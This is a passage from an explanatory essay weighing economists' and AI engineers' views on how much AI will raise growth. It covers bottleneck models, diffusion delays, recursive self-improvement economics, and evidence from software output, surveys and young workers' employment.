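| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |

In the last row, American growth would nearly double, even though the economics is the same as in the first row. Two people who agree completely about Hulten's theorem could therefore still disagree about how much AI will raise growth.

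An AI specialist can help most with the 20% figure, because it depends on what AI systems can do. Acemoglu took it from ratings of language models published in 2023. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, objects that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both effectively assume AI will not get any better. If so, an engineer who knows how fast models are improving has a good reason to reject the figure, even without knowing any economics.

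Assessing the 23% figure takes both kinds of knowledge. It comes from a study that estimated when a firm would save money by using computer vision, software that interprets images, in place of a person's eyes. An engineer can judge whether a language model is cheaper to set up than a vision system, which seems likely, since thousands of firms can share one model. But the saving also depends on wages, on how many people at each firm do the task, and on whether the firm could do without them. Labour's share of costs comes from national accounts, and expertise in AI doesn't help to estimate it.

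Hulten's theorem also leaves out some of AI's effect when firms and scientists use it to invent things. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu dismisses the effect on research in one sentence, although making research more dependent on computers could by itself double productivity growth.

### An economy with two tasks

The theorem is only accurate for small changes. Imagine an economy that makes one product, and at today's speeds each unit takes half an hour of task A and half an hour of task B. If *A* and *B* are the speeds of the two tasks compared with today, the number of units made per hour of work is

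output = 1 / (0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*)

If task A becomes 1% faster, output rises by about 0.5%, as Hulten's theorem predicts. If an AI system makes task A ten times as fast, output rises by 82%, far less than the 450% the theorem would predict for a 900% gain in half of the economy.

| Speed of task A (task B stays at 1) | Output | Share of working time spent on task A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
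| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

The theorem fails because it assumes task A's share of the economy is fixed at half, when that share shrinks as the task speeds up. Each further improvement therefore applies to less of the work. Once task A is 100 times as fast, doubling its speed again adds only 0.5% to output, while a 10% improvement in task B adds almost 10%. Task B has become a bottleneck, a task that stays slow and limits the gain from speeding up the others.

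Engineers will recognise this formula. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that if half of a program's running time goes on steps that must happen one after another, extra processors can never make the program more than twice as fast. AI specialists therefore already understand bottlenecks, but they lack the measurements for an economy, because nobody can time each part of it the way a programmer times the parts of a program.

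The standard reply to Amdahl is John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people who get a faster computer usually give it a bigger problem, and the extra work is often the kind that many processors can share. Similarly, when machines made cotton cloth cheap in Britain, people bought so much more of it that cotton became one of the country's largest industries. Where buyers respond like this, the improving part's share of the economy grows and Hulten's theorem underestimates the gain.

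When some kinds of work become more productive, the kinds that don't become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' wages have to keep up with factory wages, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. In the two-task economy, task B takes up 91% of working time after task A becomes ten times as fast. A real economy might similarly spend a growing share of its income on nurses and teachers, and its growth would then depend mainly on how quickly nursing and teaching improve.

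Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks weak links and give a more general version of the limit. Let *s* be the share of the economy's costs that goes on the tasks AI can do, and suppose AI becomes infinitely good at them. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, no amount of one task can make up for less of another. The limit disappears when σ is 1, and infinite skill at any task would then make the economy infinitely rich. In the two-task example, *s* and σ are both 0.5.

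Software is about 2% of American output. With σ at 0.5, infinitely good software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that all the thinking work someone could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy. If machines became infinitely good at all of it, output would rise by less than a fifth at their preferred σ of 0.3. It would rise by half at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75. Even an engineer who knew exactly what AI would be able to do would need σ to choose between these answers, and couldn't learn σ by testing models.

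However, the formula also shows why progress in AI could matter much more than a single example suggests. If machines also take over half of task B, the limit in the two-task economy rises from 2 to 4. If they take over all but 1% of the work, it rises to 100. How well AI does its tasks then matters far less than how many tasks still need people, and an AI specialist may have a good idea which tasks those will be.

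Weak links don't limit harm to an economy the way they limit growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they "may actually speed up the risks", because breaking one link can do great damage, as when someone uses an AI system to hack the financial system. In the two-task economy, making task A ten times as fast raises output by 82%, but making task B a tenth as fast cuts it by 82%. An economist who expects bottlenecks to slow growth therefore can't conclude from them that the danger is small.

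### Factories that kept their belts

Even an excellent machine takes time to change an economy. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric motors to explore why computers had done so little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but worked as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. This usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would knock down one that still made money. Thomas Edison's power station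 in New York opened in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. The big rise in productivity came in the 1920s.

An engineer who praised electric motors in 1885 would have been right about the motor, but could easily have misjudged when it would affect the economy by thirty years. An economist who measured factories in 1900 and concluded that electricity hardly mattered would have made a bigger mistake.

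According to AI Frontiers, electrification took 40 years and computerisation took 20. New technologies may be spreading faster, but two are too few to show a trend.

The best-known argument that AI will follow this pattern comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who specialise in AI and who also worked with Curl on legal services. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates inventing a method from making products, and both from the slower process in which people adopt the products and organisations and laws change around them. AI research can move very fast while the later stages move only as fast as institutions can change. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades.

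"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, which makes hospital records software. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but when independent researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and gave many false alarms.

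Critics reply that software spreads much more easily than factory equipment. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors, lawyers and other professionals were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. A hospital doesn't have to be rebuilt before its doctors can use a chatbot. But use can spread very quickly while the larger gains take years. A doctor who looks up a diagnosis and then works as before is like the factory owner who bought a motor and kept the belts.

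A better reply is that firms could adopt sufficiently capable AI without changing the workplace. Employers already know how to take on a new colleague who reads the manual, asks questions and learns the job, and they could take on an AI system that did all of this in the same way. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start, just as new factories were the easiest to electrify. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon be that reliable. That is a judgement about AI systems, so the dispute about how fast firms change depends partly on something AI specialists know about.

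### What if machines do the research too?

Economists have also built models of how AI could make growth much faster than any on record. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review these models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (first version 2020). Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assess the arguments for and against them in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023).

In an ordinary economy, people can turn output into more machines but not directly into more workers. A factory owner who doubles the machines without hiring more staff gets less than double the output, so growth from investment alone slows. If AI can do all the work, people can also turn output into workers, in the form of chips and robots. Doubling the machines then doubles output, and growth no longer depends on the number of people.

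AI researchers would strengthen the effect, because a better method can be reused at no extra cost. Suppose all the machines in an economy, including those that run the AI workers, double in number in ten years. Output at least doubles, and the extra AI researchers also find methods that let each machine produce 20% more. The economy then has 20% more to invest for every machine it owns, so the next doubling takes about 8.3 years, and the one after takes 6.9. If every doubling brings the same 20% improvement, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 years, by which time output would be infinite. That can't happen, so the sensible reading is that growth would keep speeding up until the economy ran short of something the model leaves out, such as energy.

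A similar loop slowly sped up growth for thousands of years, as more output fed more people and more people had more ideas. It broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could restore it, because an economy could make AI workers as fast as it could build the hardware for them. On this view, the steady growth of the past century is a poor guide to growth with AI, because labour was scarce then.

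The usual objection is that good ideas get harder to find. If the first doubling in the example brought a 20% improvement, the next 10%, then 5%, and so on, the time to double would settle at about seven years instead of shrinking to zero. That is still growth of about 10% a year, which the United States has never sustained in peacetime.

Another objection is that some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of teaching a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of tasks always need people and machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises about 3.6-fold at their preferred σ. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

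AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu, who thinks many tasks are of a kind that will remain hard for AI, with Korinek, who thinks tasks range continuously in difficulty and AI is steadily managing harder ones. If Korinek is right, AI will eventually be able to do even the wiring and the night nursing. Customers might still prefer a person for some jobs, however good the machine was. Knowing how robots are improving helps predict which tasks they will be able to do, but not what a patient's family would accept.

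Cunningham knows of only two concrete economic forecasts that allow for AI as capable as people. Output triples in 15 years in Korinek and Suh's forecast, while in Epoch AI's, AI automates everything by 2034, when world output has grown tenfold. In both, wages rise at first because human workers are the bottleneck and firms compete for them. Wages then collapse when machines can do the last tasks. If these models are right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

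### The words "labour" and "capital"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* that an economics education makes people worse at thinking about artificial general intelligence, because textbook ideas that work well for most subjects mislead for this one. His first example is the words "labour" and "capital". Labour means people, and capital means things such as machines and buildings, but economists have also learned to expect each to behave in certain ways. They expect capital to wear out and to need someone to use it, and they expect labour to learn new skills, start companies and invent things. An AI system that could do everything an ambitious adult can do would be capital by definition but would behave like labour.

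More machines make workers more valuable only while people are still needed to work them. An economist who treats AI as capital can easily overlook this condition and assume that more AI will make workers more valuable, since workers with better machines have usually earned more.

But the argument goes too far as a description of economics. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes at any single task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Trammell and Korinek study economies in which capital does all the work. These economists learned the same vocabulary as the rest of their field and still modelled machines replacing workers.

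A commenter under Byrnes's post argues that learning economics can't be the reason economists doubt that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so, because most academics in every field doubt it. The commenter also thinks economists' suspicion of grand claims makes them more accurate on average. Byrnes's point is strongest as a warning about habits. An economist who has never questioned the two categories should be less confident about fully capable AI, but one who has built a model without them has already addressed his objection.

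### Numbers that decide between slow and explosive growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the outcome depends on a number they call Φ. Below 1, growth speeds up for a while and then settles. Above 1, it keeps accelerating. They estimate it approximately as

Φ ≈ (*h* + *x* / (1 − σ)) / *g*

Here *h* is how fast people get better at the tasks they still do, *x* is how fast the share of tasks left to people is shrinking, and *g* is how fast the economy is growing at the start. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5% a year for *h*, 3% for *g* and 0.3 for σ. They compare a future in which AI continues the pattern of past automation with one in which every machine improves as fast as computers have.

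| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks left to people shrinks by | 1.7% a year | 4% a year |
| Φ in the full model | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Longer run | Settles, after a very long time, at 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

With these values, Φ reaches 1 when *x* is 1.75%, and the historical figure is 1.7%. A tiny error in measuring past automation could therefore change whether we place the economy above or below the threshold, though an explosion with Φ barely above 1 would take a very long time to arrive.

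Jones and Tonetti's measurement of automation is imprecise. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in various years, which they themselves call "heroic measurement." When they halve the automation rate that ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their paper is also a preliminary draft.

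The faster scenario also starts too early. It begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but the American economy has grown much more slowly than that since.

AI specialists can say a good deal about how *x* might change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation earlier than Jones will consider, which is partly a claim about AI. But *x* counts tasks that firms have automated, not tasks that AI could do, so an engineer's estimate of AI's capability is not enough to predict it. Economists have to estimate σ from how costs and spending responded to past changes, and σ may be different in an economy full of AI.

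The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the divide largely to weak links, which economists see as serious constraints. Jones and Tonetti's historical work gives economists good reason to think so. They calculate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Most of that growth came from giving machines new kinds of work, and AI optimists expect that process to speed up.

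### Can AI research speed itself up?

The first feedback loop to matter may be inside AI companies, where AI systems help build their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without more researchers or computers. Cunningham works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and his co-authors are mostly university economists.

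They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%, because both have been roughly tripling every year.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and makes AI research 15% more productive. Algorithms then become about 15% better, which adds roughly one more point. That point leads to another, and so on. If each point adds only 9% to research productivity, the next gain is a little under 0.6 points and the one after is about 0.3. The gains eventually die out, for a total of a little over two points including the first.

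Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has recently been about 9% per index point. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from people's own impressions.

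This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the true gain was only twofold, each point added about 4%. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine points, each of those added more than 15%, which would be enough to pass the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With no other change, that lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the acceleration would already be under way. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than assumed, each unit of it yields less and the threshold rises.

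METR's note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) calls its numbers "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that AI progress can be rapid without reinforcing itself, and that the feedback can pass the critical point before anyone sees an acceleration. An engineer who has watched several years of fast progress from inside a laboratory may therefore have the wrong evidence for judging whether such an acceleration will happen.

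Bottlenecks can stop this loop too. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that improves only one of two algorithms needed to train a model. If the total compute is the sum of what each algorithm uses, overall efficiency follows the same kind of formula as the two-task economy, and progress stalls because AI can't improve the other algorithm. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, because people report that agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also run out, since code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast.

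Only AI companies can supply most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of any laboratory's research budget spent on running AI researchers. They ask companies to publish that share, the growth in their algorithms' efficiency, and the proportion of technical advances that AI produces. The best evidence would come from an experiment that gave a better model to randomly chosen researchers and measured how much more they achieved. Engineers would have to run it, but social scientists have more practice at designing such experiments and know why people's own reports of their productivity are unreliable.

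Even an AI company that knew all these numbers could be wrong about the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. AI might improve much faster at jobs where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than at running a hospital ward. Economic growth would then stay modest during an explosion in AI research. Narrow capabilities might also lead to broad ones, for instance if an AI researcher discovered how to make systems learn new jobs from a few examples.

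How much output rises when AI becomes more capable is a separate question, and Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence on it. To measure it, researchers would need to match records of which tasks firms give to AI with records of what those firms produce. AI companies have some of the task records, but their customers and government statisticians hold the output records.

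## What do firms, jobs and output show so far?

Software is the field where researchers have come closest to matching records of AI use with records of output, because developers leave a dated record of almost every change they make. AI has also advanced furthest in software, so other industries have probably gained less.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it adds the changes to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

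The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise might have happened without AI, since everyone at the company faced the same target. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By their preferred estimate, AI had raised a developer's output by 46% by April 2026. The gain was about 12% at first and grew as developers kept using the tools.

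Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because nobody assigned the tools at random and a developer who starts using AI may change other habits in the same month. Estimates from two methods designed for gradual roll-outs were lower, with average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think those methods understate a gain that builds up over time. They also regard the company as close to a best case, because it didn't limit its developers' use of AI tools, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

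The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines of code to 61. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain. The company therefore got much more code, but these figures don't measure whether its customers got a better product.

The extra code also doubled each reviewer's load, because pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Reviewers coped partly by checking less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

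An engineer could take this as evidence that bottlenecks don't last. Human review was holding the company back, and within months the company had handed much of it to machines. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. However, badly organised code may cause no trouble until somebody needs to change it years later, and the study ended ten months after the announcement. The company removed a bottleneck if the machines review as well as people did, but otherwise it only postponed some of the work.

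The gain also depended on the age of the code. In projects started since 2022, AI raised output by 44%, but in older projects the estimated gain was 12% and not statistically significant. METR's trial, in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI, also used mature projects. Many banks and government agencies use software much older than this company's, so their developers may gain less.

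### Seventeen times as much code, 30% more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They drew the comparison from the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The tools were autocomplete, which finishes code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

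Together, the three kinds of tool multiplied the number of lines of code by about 17. But commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180% and the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, while releases (versions packaged for users) rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people use new apps, in four marketplaces including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have appeared faster since mid-2025 in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any. A growing share of new apps never find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. People also have limited time for using apps, however cheap the apps are to make.

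The dispute between engineers and economists depends heavily on the choice between these measures. Software is about 2% of American output, so by Hulten's theorem a percentage gain in software productivity raises total output by roughly one-fiftieth of that percentage.

| Measure of software output | Rise | Implied gain for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 180% | 3.6% |
| Projects | 50% | 1.0% |
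| Releases | 30% | 0.6% |
| Use of new apps | None found | 0% |

These are rough upper estimates, because many developers have not adopted all three kinds of tool and the theorem is only accurate for small changes. Acemoglu's forecast for the whole economy over ten years was 0.66%. Software alone would already have contributed five times that if output is measured by commits, but nothing if it is measured by the use of new apps. Engineers see the commits every working day, so it's understandable that they expect more than economists do.

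The benefit may not show up in app stores, because they don't include the software that companies write for their own use. Demirer and colleagues could not observe that software. For example, if a hospital's two programmers fix its booking system, the improvement won't appear in any app store.

Still, economists who believe in bottlenecks would predict this pattern. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If writing code were half the cost of a release, the gain from infinitely fast coding would be at most 26% under Jones and Tonetti's formula with an elasticity of 0.25.

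Better tools have not eased this limit so far. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so releases rose more than a quarter as much as commits. With both kinds of agent added, releases rose only a sixth as much as commits.

### Profits and the productivity J-curve

Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys. In *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported 39% in the previous year's survey.

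According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations in May and June. A two-point fall between samples of about that size is within sampling error. The respondents chose to answer, and many may not know their employer's accounts. A yes-or-no question also can't show whether the firms that benefit are benefiting more than a year ago.

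Profit is also a poor measure of what the economy gains. If every accounting firm adopts the same tool, competition may force them all to cut their fees. Their clients would then get the savings and the firms' earnings would stay flat.

The result could be flat partly because few organisations use AI heavily. Only 12% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey also tracks adoption among American firms. But adoption rates are a weak guide to economic effects, because a firm that uses a chatbot to write emails may count as an adopter just like one that has rebuilt its work around AI.

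In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, such as accounting, teaching and software development. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one at work, but only 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3% of working time.

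Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. At workplaces with active AI initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots. Some of these tasks were useful in themselves, such as drafting new material. Others, such as checking the chatbot's output for errors or writing rules for its use, were needed only because people used chatbots.

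Such costs are central to the best-known explanation for delayed returns, the productivity J-curve. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described it in 2021. A firm that adopts a major technology has to train its staff and redesign how they work. Its accounts record the wages paid for this work, but national statistics mostly don't count the new skills and procedures as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first, then rises when the investment pays off.

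Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day. The firm takes five of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%. A statistician who looked only at that year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive. When the five return, the new procedures let everyone make 10% more, and output reaches 110. Measured from the low point, productivity has risen by almost 16%, which overstates the true gain of 10%.

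Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the J-curve's low point in Denmark, where employers had spent a good deal on training and oversight with no effect yet on earnings or hours. The J-curve is a plausible explanation, but firms would also have spent money without seeing gains at this stage if the technology were simply disappointing. Supporters of the J-curve need to show that the firms that invested first later pull ahead of the rest.

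The software company that He and colleagues studied fits only part of the J-curve. Most of its gain came after months of practice, but developers' output rose as soon as they adopted AI instead of falling first. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the company's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

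The strongest sign that AI may already be affecting employment concerns people in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (89% of its earlier level instead of 110%). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

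The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more young workers lost or left their jobs. Amodei expected job losses to begin with reduced hiring. Employment of young workers also fell most steeply in occupations where people mostly get Claude to do a task for them. It didn't follow the same pattern in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do the task themselves.

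However, exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI. They are mostly office jobs, graduates hold a large share of them, and people can do many of them from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for some of these differences. The table compares workers aged 22–25 in the most and least exposed groups.

| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth (percentage points) |
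|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the shortfall, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. People can reasonably disagree about which row to believe. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge taught at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, so the larger figure is better. The smaller figure is better if the pandemic damaged graduates' education or the market for graduates weakened for some other reason.

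The timing of the decline is ambiguous too. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, but they began to decline relative to other occupations well before ChatGPT. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, they were back to about their relative position of 2018–2019, and then they kept falling. The end of the pandemic boom can't explain that later fall. But a decline that started before ChatGPT probably had at least one other cause, which may have continued after the release.

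Remote work could be that cause. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so an employer whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the payroll records allowed and still found that exposure predicted a decline. They suspect the results differ because the data do. Until someone explains the difference, remote work remains a serious alternative explanation to AI.

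The 19% may not hold for the whole country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some of the young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar jobs at firms outside the sample.

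### The same decline in Denmark, with or without AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell which firms in their sample had adopted AI, because ADP keeps its clients anonymous. Humlum and Vestergaard could, since they linked their survey to Danish employment records up to December 2024. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

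They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in the United States. But the employers who had adopted chatbots weren't driving it. Hiring of young people changed similarly at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and workplaces that didn't. If companies were hiring fewer juniors because they had adopted AI, the decline should have been steeper at those that adopted it.

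The Danish result is the best evidence against blaming AI for the missing jobs, but AI could still have reduced hiring at firms that hadn't adopted it. An employer without chatbots might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or because it has lost customers to a competitor that uses AI. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss this effect. The records also end before the coding agents that produced the largest gains in software became common.

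Humlum and Vestergaard did find one change in people's careers. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings. Too few users moved to raise the average. People who change jobs often get a raise anyway, so chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

### What national figures could detect

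Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) measured how quickly the mix of occupations changed across the whole American labour market, rather than in one age group, in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk, as its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI became widespread, and exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment.

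An update in early 2026 showed similar results. Fortune's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reported that people who had worked in jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed any longer than before. Amazon had just cut 16,000 jobs during a push into AI, although the company blamed bureaucracy. Layoffs at companies pursuing AI are weak evidence that AI is replacing workers in any case, since executives may prefer to attribute cuts to new technology when falling sales made them necessary.

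This method would catch a large upheaval whatever its cause, but it could easily miss the problem Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe. In their sample, fewer than one worker in ten is aged 22–25, and about 57% of those were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. If employment among these young workers had kept pace, it would be higher by about 21% of its original level. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, even if AI caused the entire gap and none of these workers found other jobs. A recession or a change in immigration could hide an effect of that size.

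Employment in the payroll sample grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The sample therefore shows no sign yet of the broad job losses Amodei warned of, although his range extends to 2030. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) attributed weak hiring more to economic conditions and government policy than to automation.

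AI's effect is also hard to detect in national productivity figures. If half of all workers used AI, saved 3% of their time, as the Danish chatbot users did on average, and spent all of that time on equally valuable work, output per hour would rise by about 1.5%. Spread over the two years between ChatGPT's release and the Danish survey, that is about 0.75 percentage points a year. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next because of recessions, recoveries and revisions to the data. The true gain was probably smaller, because the Danish survey covered only occupations highly exposed to AI.

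### Slow diffusion or the start of a steep curve?

Small effects so far don't show which camp is right about the future. Suppose AI added 0.2% to output this year. In four years, that gain would reach 1% if it rose by 0.2 percentage points each year, or 3.2% if it doubled each year. Ordinary revisions to national statistics could hide the difference between these two paths for a year or two.

The evidence favours the economists on how gains on individual tasks affect output. When economists first applied the idea of bottlenecks to AI, it was a theoretical argument. Researchers have now measured bottlenecks in reviewing, releasing and finding users for software, the industry where AI works best. Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, a gap that engineers have to explain if they assume more commits will soon mean proportionally more software.

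The engineers have been more accurate about what the tools can do, and perhaps about who is at risk. Acemoglu based his estimate on experiments in which AI cut labour costs by about 27%, and coding agents have since produced larger gains on individual tasks. Amodei singled out entry-level office workers, the group whose employment has fallen. However, the main cause may turn out to be remote work or a weak market for graduates rather than AI.

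He and colleagues tried to tell whether the gains come from better models or from practice by checking whether output jumped when new models came out. They also tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model appeared, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month, so any date in that period would have appeared to have an effect.

Companies that adopt AI later could provide a better test. The developers in that study doubled their output after about nine months of use. If developers at a similar company start in 2027 and double theirs within weeks, the models must have become easier to benefit from, and old adoption curves will be a poor guide. If they also need nine months, the delay comes from people and organisations, and better models won't shorten it much.

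In software, the ratio of releases to commits should rise if AI can do the reviewing, testing and packaging as well as the coding. So far it has fallen with each new kind of tool, as economists would expect if people remain the bottleneck.

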